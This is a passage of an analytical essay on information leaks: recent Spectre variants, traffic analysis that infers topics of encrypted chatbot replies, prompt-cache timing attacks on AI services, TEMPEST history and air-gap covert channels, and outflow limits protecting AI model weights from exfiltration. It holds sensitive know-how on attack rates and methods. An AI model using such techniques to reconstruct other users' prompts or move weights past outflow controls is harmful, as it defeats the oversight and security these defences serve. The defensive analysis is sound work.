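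The main defence against Meltdown, KAISER, removes almost all of the kernel's memory from the addresses that an ordinary program can use. Linux, Windows and macOS adopted versions of it. A few areas have to stay reachable, and although they hold no passwords or keys, they may contain clues to where the kernel keeps its data. KAISER does not protect against Spectre. Making processors execute every instruction in order would stop Meltdown, but Lipp and colleagues expected the loss of speed to be devastating.

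### Processor leaks in 2025 and 2026

Chip makers and operating system developers responded to one form of Spectre by clearing or separating the processor's prediction records whenever the processor switches between a program and the kernel. Researchers have since found several ways around these defences. In 2025, a group at ETH Zurich discovered that carefully ordered instructions on Intel processors could expose other users' data. SciTechDaily put the rate at 5,000 bytes per second. Researchers at the university also found VMScape, which affects AMD's Zen processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets* explains that a cloud customer's virtual machine can use it to read secrets from the hypervisor, the software that runs all the virtual machines on a server.

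*TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) exploits the gap between the moment the processor cleans its prediction records and the moment it next uses them. Processors constantly pause to handle interrupts from timers and other hardware. According to MIT News, an ordinary program can set a timer so that an interrupt falls in this gap, and handling the interrupt contaminates the records again.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack read kernel memory on an AMD Zen 2 machine at 5.47 bytes per second, with about 92 percent accuracy, with all of Linux's default defences against this form of Spectre turned on. The attack found and read the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts. AMD told the researchers it was planning a kernel patch.

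Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) gave no new guidance. The company argued that its existing advice covered the behaviour and said it had seen no complete real-world attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan defeated two protections on Intel chips, which weakens the company's position, though causing a wrong prediction is only the first step in stealing a file.

The most thorough recent test involved Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs for thousands of customers on servers near their users. To start these programs quickly, Cloudflare puts many customers' programs into one process and relies on the JavaScript engine to separate them. The company had frozen the clocks available to the programs while they were computing. It also monitored the processor for signs of Spectre and moved suspicious programs into separate processes. An earlier attack had leaked only 120 bits per hour, or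 one bit every 30 seconds. In its monitoring, Cloudflare assumed that nobody could steal anything useful in 30 seconds.

Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, raised the rate to 12 bits per second at 99.16 percent accuracy. They worked with Cloudflare and stole a login token from their own victim program. Their fastest attack ran at night on a machine that was 10 to 25 percent busy. The National Computer Security Center had told analysts to assume this kind of quiet period.

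Their attack got around the frozen clocks by requesting the time from another program over a network connection. Even a computer 1,200 kilometres away was accurate to within hundreds of microseconds. Schwarzl and colleagues concluded that nobody can stop a program from using such a clock if it is allowed to connect to other machines. Fuzzy time would have the same problem. The monitoring failed partly because it moved a suspicious program only after the program had finished, and such a program could run for more than 20 hours. The network traffic also made the attack look less suspicious.

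Cloudflare then assigned a hardware key to each customer's area of memory, so that the processor blocks access without the right key. Only about 12 keys are available. Assigning them at random would block 11 of every 12 attempts to read another customer's memory, so the company rotates them so that neighbouring areas never share a key. It also changed the JavaScript engine to limit the addresses a program can use. The researchers confirmed in a local test that this second change stops their attack, but they thought other forms of Spectre might still work. They said the overhead of hardware isolation schemes in such a heavily shared service was unclear. Clearing the cache between processes, as time protection does, would not have helped because the victim and the attacker were in the same process.

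Processor makers do not try to close every leak. A server's owner can use the techniques in TDXRay to trace the memory accesses of supposedly confidential virtual machines, but AMD's *TDXRay* explains that the company considers these techniques outside its threat model. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) recommends constant-time algorithms for another leak, a remedy that leaves most ordinary software unprotected. AMD also told software developers that its existing advice still applied to a leak through the part of the processor that schedules instructions.

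Much of the work on systems that depend on isolation now concerns such leaks. One such system is Qubes OS, an operating system that keeps a user's activities in separate virtual machines. *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (2026) counts 73 Qubes security bulletins since 2018, 23 of which concern these leaks or processor microcode.

### The new rates beside the old marks

Once converted to bits, the rates can be compared with the Orange Book's thresholds of 100 bits per second for a "high" rate and 1 bit per second for an acceptable one.

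| Leak | Where the data leaks from | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, data in the nearest cache | Kernel | About 4.7 million |
| Spectre, first published code | Another part of the same program | About 80,000 |
| ETH Zurich's Intel leak, 2025 | Other users | About 40,000 |
| Spectre, Google Project Zero | Kernel | About 16,000 |
| Meltdown, uncached data, before improvement | Kernel | Under 80 |
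| Trujillo and Yan's attack, 2026 | Kernel | About 44 |
| Schwarzl and colleagues' attack, 2026 | Another customer in the same process | 12 |

Both attacks from 2026 fall below the "high" mark. Trujillo and Yan's attack is about as fast as the inode table channel in Secure Xenix, at 48 bits per second, but it is more dangerous because it needs only the attacker's own program, whereas the inode table channel is useful only after someone with a high clearance has run a Trojan horse. Once Trujillo and Yan's attack has found a 100-byte password record, it can read the record in about 18 seconds.

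These figures are also the rates that particular researchers achieved, whereas the Orange Book called for a channel's maximum rate. At Cloudflare, one attack was 360 times faster than the previous one. A low measured rate is therefore weak evidence that a leak is harmless, even when a secret would take too long to steal at that rate.

### Reading the shape of an encrypted conversation

An eavesdropper on a network can learn about a message without sharing a processor with the victim, because encryption usually hides the message's content but not its length or timing. AI chatbots generate text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Each encrypted packet is longer than its contents by a constant amount. If that constant is 100 bytes, packets of 104, 105 and 103 bytes contain tokens of 4, 5 and 3 characters.

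In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into likely sentences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they could reconstruct 27 percent of responses and infer the topic of 53 percent. Cloudflare, which runs AI services, responded by adding text of random length to each token it sends.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft looked for a single topic instead of the exact words. They imagined an internet provider or government that wants to know who is asking about something forbidden. They chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and used a language model to help write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on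 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

They measured precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A combined score summarises precision at every level of recall, and a perfect score is 100 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. (McDonald and Bar Or write 98, but four of the 17 fall slightly short of that in their results.) The lowest score was 71 percent, for an Amazon model. Packet sizes were usually more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a perfect score and timing alone gave 64 percent.

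An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic needs an extremely low false alarm rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of the others produces about 100 false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or projected that at this ratio the attack would still have 100 percent precision for 17 models if the eavesdropper accepted catching only 5 to 20 percent of the relevant conversations. For eight models, it would have the same precision even when catching 50 percent.

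These projections depend on very few observations. For four models, precision drops from 100 to 10.5 percent when recall rises to 50 percent. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would cause exactly this drop, because it corresponds to 4.3 false alarms in 10,000 conversations against half a real case:

0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10.5 percent.

A projected precision of 100 percent seems to mean that no false alarm occurred in about 2,340 attempts. That result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3 in 2,340, or 13 in 10,000. At that upper rate and 20 percent recall, more than 98 percent of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The similar results for so many models make a rate that high less likely, and McDonald and Bar Or advised a conservative reading. Real eavesdroppers might also do better, since the classifiers improved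 with more training data and several conversations with the same person would provide more evidence.

This leak is tiny when measured in bits. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, even a perfect classifier reveals an average of only 0.0015 bit per conversation. If each answer takes ten seconds, that is 0.00015 bit per second, far below the 0.1 bit per second that the Orange Book let developers ignore. The average is low because most conversations reveal almost nothing, but the leak could still be enough to get someone arrested if the classifier flags their conversation.

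### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft added random text to each packet, much as Cloudflare had. The researchers measured how much of the leak remained after this and two other defences:

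| Defence | Model tested | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each packet | GPT-4o mini at Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens sent together | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets inserted at random | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Adding random text leaves the timing unchanged, and the general pattern of sizes is still visible over a long answer, but McDonald and Bar Or judged that random text probably made the attack impractical with current techniques. Sending tokens in groups of five worked better for most models than the table suggests, because it worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. But some services that already grouped their tokens still leaked, and larger groups make the text appear less smoothly. Fake packets keep the text flowing but double or triple the traffic. Sending packets of equal size at fixed intervals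 would give stronger protection but use much more bandwidth and add considerable delay.

Later work tries to infer more than topics. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tests whether an eavesdropper can identify the model behind a service, the category of a prompt and the task that several cooperating AI agents are performing. It notes that laboratory results may not carry over to real traffic, where network conditions change and defences adapt. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the categories) of 97.7 percent for identifying models in a large benchmark. It also describes AgentPrint, which identifies the agent behind the traffic with a score of 0.866 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The same paper notes that an observer needs access to the network path and separately trained classifiers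 for each agent and provider, and still gets only a probable answer.

### Shared prompt caches

AI services also have a leak much like the one through a processor's cache. A model must process the whole prompt before it answers, which takes time and money. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, so providers store the results for recently processed text and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains that the first token of the answer then arrives sooner. If customers share this cache, one of them can use this timing to test whether another has recently sent a certain text. By trying many possible beginnings, an attacker may be able to reconstruct a prompt piece by piece.

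In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for such differences in response time. They found caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The timing also provided evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching and comparison, was a decoder-only Transformer, a design detail the company had not published.

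Some services also reuse results for prompts with similar meanings, so an attacker doesn't have to guess the exact words. McDonald and Bar Or describe work by Zheng and colleagues, who used the faster responses to infer what other people's prompts were about.

A separate cache for each customer closes the leak between customers, but the service then has to process the same text again for each customer. It may also be unclear who counts as one customer. *CacheProbe* examines gateways, which pass their users' requests on to model providers. If a gateway sends every request through a single account, its users could still learn about one another's prompts even when the provider keeps a separate cache for each account.

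## Leaks across an air gap: grading by distance, and what attackers have used

An air gap is the absence of any network connection to less trusted systems. It denies eavesdroppers the network access they need to monitor encrypted traffic, but the computer still gives off radio waves, sound, heat and light. Engineers call such a signal a compromising emanation if it unintentionally reveals the data being processed. Governments grade these leaks mainly by how far away somebody could receive them.

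### From Bell Laboratories to TEMPEST

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, gave this problem the cover name TEMPEST and has released part of its history of the subject. *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009) identifies the NSA's *TEMPEST* as an article by Jeffrey Friedman from a 1972 issue of the agency's journal.

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with one-time tapes. A mixing device combined each character of the message with a random one from the tape, and Cipher Machines and Cryptology calls the result absolutely unbreakable. In 1943, a researcher testing one of these mixers at a Bell Telephone laboratory noticed a spike on an oscilloscope across the room each time the machine stepped. The spikes revealed the message it was encrypting.

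Bell told the Army's Signal Corps, which doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up their equipment in a building in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) across the street from a Signal Corps cipher office. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had about 75 percent of the text the office had been processing.

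Bell suggested shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, and masking its emissions with other signals. It built a shielded and filtered mixer, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat and made maintenance extremely difficult. The Corps instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. If the article's wording is exact, the zone extended only 50 feet from its centre, although Bell had just read messages from 80 feet away.

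After the war, people forgot the problem until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951 with the same type of mixer. The CIA had read plain text a quarter of a mile along the signal line. Filters dealt fairly well with the signals on the wires, but the machines continued to radiate through the air. A new policy therefore gave cipher offices three options:

- control a zone of 200 feet in all directions;
- run at least ten teletypewriters at once, so that their signals mask each other;
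- get a waiver.

NSA admits that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone the agency thought most stations could maintain, although interception from that far away would also have been very difficult with the instruments of the time. The Orange Book's mark of 1 bit per second had a similar origin. According to the same NSA article, some emissions travel half a mile or more through the air, and a mile or more along power lines or water pipes.

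The agency then tested its other cipher machines, and all of them radiated. Engineers changed the teletypewriters so that each character produced a single spike instead of five. But the size of the spike depended on the character, so analysts could still read the text quickly.

The machines also leaked through sound. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone outside the room was usually enough to spoil a recording. But a microphone inside the room could make a recording clear enough to exploit, and soundproofing made this easier by reducing echoes. Censors have blacked out most of the article after this point, including the sections headed "Seismics" and "Flooding".

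### Van Eck's television set

The subject reached a wider public in 1985, when Wim van Eck, a researcher at the Dutch telephone company's laboratory, published *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*. A cathode-ray screen of that period drew its picture line by line, and its electronics radiated a signal that varied with the brightness. The signal resembled a television broadcast without the pulses that mark where each line and picture begins.

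According to *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, van Eck showed on a BBC programme that an ordinary television set could reconstruct the image on a computer screen from a distance if manually controlled oscillators supplied the synchronization pulses. Later academic measurements in ordinary, unshielded offices also covered liquid-crystal displays.

A screen is a convenient target because it repeats itself. Many displays redraw the picture 60 times a second, even if nothing on it has changed. An eavesdropper can add up the copies, which strengthens the picture more than the random noise. Adding *n* copies improves the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of *n*. In open air, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. If one copy is just readable at a distance *d*, then *n* copies are readable at

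*d* × √*n*.

One second of an unchanging picture provides 60 copies of the signal and extends the range nearly eightfold, so a signal readable at 20 metres from one copy can be read at about 155 metres. In practice the gain is smaller, because the receiver must stay exactly in step with the screen, and because walls and other equipment interfere. Even so, any safe distance depends on an assumption about how long the eavesdropper can listen.

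### Levels for equipment, zones for rooms

TEMPEST now refers both to attacks through compromising emanations and to protection against them, according to the glossary of BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. Alcaras and Gaeng (2024), in *TEMPEST standards and guides*, divide the standards into three groups, which cover equipment testing, the zoning of buildings, and installation.

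In an equipment test, the laboratory measures emissions at many frequencies and from several angles. The NATO standard, SDIP-27, has Levels A, B and C, with A the strictest. The US standard, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, has Levels I, II and III. NIST's *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* describes these as the highest, moderate and least containment of classified signals.

To zone a room, inspectors measure how much a signal weakens between the equipment and the nearest place where an outsider could set up a receiver. A wall can therefore make up for a short distance, but a window, door or water pipe can cancel the benefit of a long one. A higher zone number means the room is better protected and can hold equipment whose emissions are less strictly suppressed.

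The manufacturer Interelectronix's *Tempest* matches the systems as follows:

| NATO level | US level | Zone | Approximate distance to the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | 0 | 1 metre |
| B | II | 1 | 20 metres |
| C | III | 2 | 100 metres |

Interelectronix numbers the zones from 0 in its main table but from 1 in its list of distances. The table above starts from 0 because BSI also assigns Level A to Zone 0. BSI has a Zone 3 as well, for the best-protected rooms. A BSI "Zone 1 device" may be used in Zones 1 to 3, a "Zone 2 device" in Zones 2 and 3, and a "Zone 3 device" only in Zone 3.

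Suppose a ministry wants to process Secret documents in a room whose nearest public space is a car park 20 metres away. If the walls hardly weaken the signal, the room is in Zone 1 and needs Level B equipment. Level C equipment is meant for a receiver 100 metres away, and between 20 and 100 metres a signal in open air weakens by

20 × log₁₀(100/20) ≈ 14 decibels,

or a factor of 25 in power. If inspectors find that the walls weaken it by at least 14 decibels at every relevant frequency, the room counts as Zone 2 and Level C is enough. But if another organisation rents the office next door, its staff could put a receiver within a metre or so of the equipment. The room then falls into Zone 0, and the ministry needs Level A equipment, a shielded room or a different office.

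The public distances are only a rough guide to the official method. The emission limits are secret, and anecdotal evidence suggests they are several orders of magnitude stricter than the civilian rules on radio interference. Cryptome (1999) published a transcription of the US standard in which the censors had removed even some headings from the section on limits. One surviving heading covers "BLACK" lines, the wiring for data that is unclassified or encrypted. These lines must not pick up signals from the "RED" equipment that handles secrets.

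Keeping the emission limits secret stops an attacker from learning how sensitive a receiver the defenders expect. It also stops outsiders from checking the limits, as they could with the Orange Book's published thresholds, so a buyer of TEMPEST equipment has to trust the certificate. For products on its Level I list, NSA certifies the manufacturer's quality controls as well as the test results, because a loose joint in one unit's casing could let the signal out.

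A buyer also cannot learn from a level or zone how fast data could leak. The omission makes sense for a screen or a cipher machine, which exposes data as fast as it processes it. It makes less sense if software inside the machine sends the signal on purpose, because that software can send more slowly to reach further, just as an eavesdropper can read a screen from further away when the picture is repeated.

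### Sending data between unconnected machines

Since about 2014, researchers have built many covert channels that cross air gaps. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) reviews this work, much of it by Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In these experiments, malware on the isolated computer deliberately varies something physical, and a nearby device picks it up.

The experiments differ enormously in speed and range. The figures for most experiments in the table come from *TrojPix*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, and *SPECTER*, by Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026), which compare their own results with earlier ones. Each research group chose its own test conditions, so small differences mean little.

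| Medium | Experiment | Bits per second | Distance | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | BitWhisper | 0.002 | 0.4 m | Receiver is an adjacent computer with a heat sensor |
| Ultrasound | AcousticMesh | 20 | 19.7 m | Loudspeakers; blocked by walls |
| Light | CTRL-ALT-LED | 3,330 | 9 m | Keyboard lights; needs a clear view |
| Magnetic field | ODINI | 40 | 1 m | Passes through radio shielding |
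| Mains current | PowerHammer | 1,000 | 2 m | Sensor on the power line |
| USB power | SPECTER (2026) | 0.2–1 | Attached phone, or a view of the device | Needs administrator rights |
| Radio | AirHopper | 480 | 7 m | Receiver can be a mobile phone |
| Radio | BitJabber | 300,000 | 3 m | Uses the computer's memory |
| Radio | TEMPEST-LoRa (2025) | 21,600 | 82–88 m | Uses a video cable; visible on the screen |
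| Radio | TrojPix (2026) | 8.1 million | 20 m | Uses a video cable; directional antenna |
| Radio | TrojPix (2026) | One complete packet | 208 m | Outdoors |

The fastest channel in the table is about four billion times as fast as the slowest. BitWhisper would need about 18 hours to leak a 128-bit key, with the two computers almost touching. SPECTER would need between two and eleven minutes, although its rate is in the range that the Orange Book describes as acceptable in most applications.

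*TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) is one of two experiments from 2025 and 2026 that greatly extended the reach of radio channels. It makes a video cable emit signals that imitate LoRa, a radio standard for low-power sensors, so that commercial LoRa equipment can receive them. Hackaday's *Video Cable Becomes Transmitter With TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) gives the range as 81.7 metres, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 87.5 metres. Anyone who looked at the screen would notice the attack.

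TrojPix also uses the video cable, but it changes the picture so slightly that none of 50 volunteers saw a difference. The malware needs no special privileges. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 monitors and 15 cables, all commercial products, at 20 metres. About 99 percent of the bits arrived correctly, and error correction repaired the rest. At 10 metres, they copied a 10-megabyte file in 41.6 seconds.

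The headline figures of 8.1 megabits per second and 208 metres come from separate tests, so nobody has shown that the channel reaches both at once. At 120 metres, about 91 percent of the raw bits were correct. That may sound like a serious weakness, but if the errors are independent, a channel with 9 percent errors still has 56 percent of its error-free capacity:

1 − *H*(0.09) ≈ 0.56,

where *H* is the entropy of a bit that is wrong 9 percent of the time.

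Some obvious defences achieve little. Wrapping the cable in copper mesh reduced the share of correct bits at 20 metres to 91 percent, which by the same calculation left more than half the capacity. Running three other monitors within half a metre of the target reduced the share only from 99.2 to 98.8 percent. A receiver that knows what pattern to look for can pick it out from among similar machines, although the 1951 policy had relied on ten teletypewriters to mask each other. Zhang and colleagues recommend fibre-optic video cables, which would remove the radio source rather than weaken its signal.

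A car park 100 metres wide is therefore not reliable protection for an ordinary office computer that holds secrets. Zhang and colleagues did not test certified equipment, so their results don't show whether TrojPix would work against it.

Closing one medium often leads researchers to try another. Some sites remove or disable loudspeakers to create an "audio gap", so researchers have sent data through the noise of cooling fans, hard disks and power supplies. Guri (2024), in *PIXHELL Attack*, used the faint sound of an LCD screen, which a receiver could pick up 2 metres away. A metal enclosure that stops radio waves lets slowly changing magnetic fields through, although the receiver must be within about a metre. Vibrations can travel through a table to a phone lying on it.

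### Malware inside, a receiver nearby

All of these experiments start after the most difficult part of a real attack, which is getting into the isolated network. Ben-Gurion University researchers said in a conference presentation that they assume the attacker "already has a foothold" there. The malware must also find the right data and run undetected while sending it. TEMPEST was designed for a different case, in which the equipment has not been compromised and the eavesdropper only has to listen.

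The attacker also needs a receiver within range. It might be a visitor's phone, an infected computer on a neighbouring desk or a camera with a view through the window. *SmartAttack* (2025) considers a smartwatch, which an employee may wear into a room where phones are forbidden. SPECTER requires someone to leave a phone charging from the isolated computer, watch a device attached to the computer or hold an antenna against its USB cable.

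Choi and colleagues are unusually frank about how noticeable their channel is: it can trigger notifications on the computer, make the phone's charging symbol appear and disappear, and interrupt the mouse. They conclude that the attacker may have to wait until nobody is at the desk. Many other experiments carefully measure rate and range but do not involve security staff who are looking for the leak.

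These assumptions make the attacks harder but not impossible. Guri lists several ways into an isolated network: infected USB drives, tampering with software or hardware before delivery, configuration mistakes and insiders. In 2008, the worm Agent.btz got into classified US military networks on a USB drive. According to the Ben-Gurion presentation, someone had left the drive in the car park of a base in the Middle East, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing the worm. The Department of Defense then banned removable flash drives.

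### What spies are known to have done

Spies exploited stray signals long before computers. In the First World War, field telephones often used a single wire and returned the current through the ground, so the enemy could listen by connecting metal rods in the earth to an amplifier. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* uses this example partly because there are few published cases of attackers gaining a practical benefit from compromising emanations.

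The declassified evidence from the Cold War is suggestive but incomplete. Searchers found microphones in US cipher rooms or embassies in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow. The NSA thought they were probably there to record conversations, but they could also have picked up the sound of the cipher machines well enough for analysts to exploit. In 1962, an officer in Japan found a hidden antenna about a hundred feet from a US cipher office, but it was gone by the next day. In 1964, Americans found more than 40 microphones in the Moscow embassy, along with a large metal grid in the ceiling above the communications area.

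Soviet engineers clearly knew about the problem. In 1954, the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, even though teletypewriters were quieter. These limits don't show how many messages the Soviets read. By 1960, British intelligence had detected traces of plain text on the encrypted telex line of the French embassy in London.

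In 1984, US investigators found Soviet implants in IBM electric typewriters at the Moscow embassy and the Leningrad consulate. The implants sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and sent the text out by radio. This was a leak from an unconnected machine, but it wasn't a compromising emanation, because the Soviets had added a transmitter. An attacker who can alter the hardware doesn't need to make a video cable act as an antenna. US spies appear to have had similar tools. *USBee* (Guri, Monitz and Elovici, 2016) mentions USB connectors with hidden radio transmitters, which were listed in a leaked NSA catalogue.

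There is much less public evidence of attackers using covert channels proper. Millen recalled that Bob Morris answered "Yes" when asked about malicious use, but that answer doesn't show that anyone has crossed an air gap with one.

The best systematic evidence comes from the security company ESET (2021), which reviewed all 17 publicly known sets of malware designed for air-gapped networks. All 17 were for espionage and carried data on USB drives. ESET found no case of actual or suspected transmission by sound, light, heat or radio. It mentioned alleged sightings elsewhere, but none that had been publicly analysed and peer reviewed.

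In the usual attack, malware infects an internet-connected office computer and hides a copy of itself on any USB drive an employee plugs in. When the employee uses the drive on the isolated network, the malware collects files and hides them on the drive too. The files get out when the employee next uses the drive in the office. About half of the malware sets could only bring data out, while the others could also take new commands in.

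Later cases follow the same pattern. TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn’t enough* reports that ESET found a group that had compromised isolated systems at three European government organisations. Park's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026) describes a North Korean campaign against air-gapped networks that Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One of the campaign's tools uses hidden folders on USB drives to pass commands and prepare stolen files for removal, according to Security Affairs' *APT37 combines cloud storage and USB implants to infiltrate air-gapped systems*.

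In 2026, the company Sygnia reported that a group linked to China had spent almost ten years in a large organisation's isolated network. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* calls the network air-gapped, but the attackers reached it through a chain of compromised servers, the first of which was on the internet. The network had no direct internet connection, but because it was connected to less trusted machines, it had no air gap in the strict sense, and the attackers did not need a physical channel.

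### Should rarity lower a grade?

ESET argues that organisations should first defend themselves against what attackers are known to do, before they worry about techniques that have never appeared in a publicly disclosed attack. As advice on what to buy first, this is sound. A site that lets employees carry unchecked USB drives in and out gains little from shielding its video cables. If a 64-gigabyte drive leaves once a week, its average capacity is

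64 × 10⁹ × 8 / 604,800 ≈ 850,000 bits per second,

which is more than any channel in the table except TrojPix at close range. Nobody has to stand outside with an antenna, either.

Physical channels may be so rare because USB drives offer an easier way out, but that reason holds only while drives are available. If a site bans drives, or replaces them with a one-way link into the isolated network, an attacker who is already inside loses the easiest route. Recorded attacks at sites with USB drives provide little evidence of what that attacker would do next.

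Zero cases out of 17 is also weak evidence against the use of physical channels. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with physical channels in up to 16 percent of all such malware. But the sample is skewed toward malware that travels by USB drive, which leaves copies on office computers where antivirus software can report them. Malware that sends by radio may leave nothing outside the isolated network. ESET acknowledges that it gets no reports from such networks and that this creates "a significant blind spot". Several of the 17 sets had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

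An attack's rarity therefore shouldn't change a grade that describes what a leak can do. Grades based on emission levels, capacity or attack potential leave out how often anyone has used an attack, and including it would make them less useful. Those deciding how to protect a particular site should consider this frequency, along with the value of the site's secrets and the cost of protection. The US market for TEMPEST equipment was worth more than a billion dollars a year in 1990, so buying it for every office because of a laboratory result would have been wasteful.

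To settle the question in 1943, the Signal Corps asked the engineers to show that they could read its messages from across the street, under working conditions, without waiting for evidence that the enemy was doing so. An organisation that has already dealt with its USB drives can likewise test its own rooms with its own equipment. It would learn more from that than from the absence of reported attacks.

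## Limits on outflow: why they protect AI model weights better than short secrets

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone who gets hold of them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The weights of a large model fill a terabyte or more, so stealing them takes a fast channel or a lot of time. An encryption key is so short that it can leak through almost any channel. A limit on how many bits per second can leave the system therefore protects weights much better than keys.

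### A terabyte against 256 bits

Mistral AI says that Mistral Large 4, its October 2026 model, has about 1.05 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 8.4 trillion bits. The table compares them with three smaller secrets: a 100-megabyte adapter (a set of extra weights that fits a public model to a private purpose), a 20-page description of a training method, and a 256-bit key.

| Rate | Weights | Adapter | 20 pages | Key |
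|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 266,000 years | 25 years | 3.7 days | 4 minutes |
| 100 bits per second | 2,660 years | 93 days | 53 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.3 hours | 0.8 second | Under a millisecond | Under a microsecond |

Limiting leaks to either of the Orange Book's thresholds, 1 or 100 bits per second, would protect the weights for longer than they would be useful. Neither limit would protect the key, which has the same weakness as the session key in the National Computer Security Center's example. The weights don't fit neatly into either of Carrara and Adams's two groups, because they are a fixed secret but so large that only a sustained leak threatens them.

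However, the marks apply to one channel at a time, and a large AI service runs on many servers. If an attacker controlled 10,000 of them and each leaked a different part of the weights at 100 bits per second, the attacker would have the whole model in 97 days.

### Capping everything that leaves

An outflow limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. The cap applies to the total, so an attacker gains nothing by combining channels that share the capped connection. The defender also doesn't have to find the channels first, which was the most laborious part of securing a multilevel system.

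Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued for such limits in 2024. Weights are very large files, unlike emails and source code, so with a cap on uploads, even an attacker who had completely taken over the servers might be unable to get them out. The cap is also relatively simple to enforce.

The AI company Anthropic announced a limit of this kind in May 2025. It was one of more than 100 new security controls under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard in the company's policy for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic adopted the standard for its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, although it had not yet determined that the model needed it.

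Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the outflow controls "preliminary" and "experimental", and gives no rate for them. The reasoning is that the weights are so large that stealing them creates unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. To set up the controls, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It said that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

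The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as untargeted attacks by states. It does not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by employees who can get access to systems that process the weights. In its shorter announcement, the company said it would keep improving its outflow controls and its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

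A cap on network outflow does not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive. Mistral Large 4 would fit on seventeen 64-gigabyte USB drives or a single two-terabyte one. Anthropic separately requires a second person to approve any access to its model weights, which addresses part of this risk.

### Security levels named after the attacker

The best-known scale for the protection of weights grades by the attacker. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise its five security levels roughly as follows:

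| Level | What the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Most of those attackers' top-priority operations |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others because it requires only that somebody could "plausibly" claim the system would hold. Anthropic's ASL-3 is closest to SL3, but it leaves out the insiders best placed to steal the weights.

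The approach resembles attack potential in the Common Criteria, but the RAND group started with attackers instead of attacks. The group sorted attackers into categories, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the group then estimated which of 38 attack methods each category could use and recommended preliminary benchmarks for each level.

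This threat model includes the physical leaks described in the TEMPEST literature. Nevo's follow-up proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists compromising emanations and digital access to air-gapped networks among the attacks to prepare for. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) cites the RAND report as one of the sources for the idea of limiting the total number of bits that leave a data centre.

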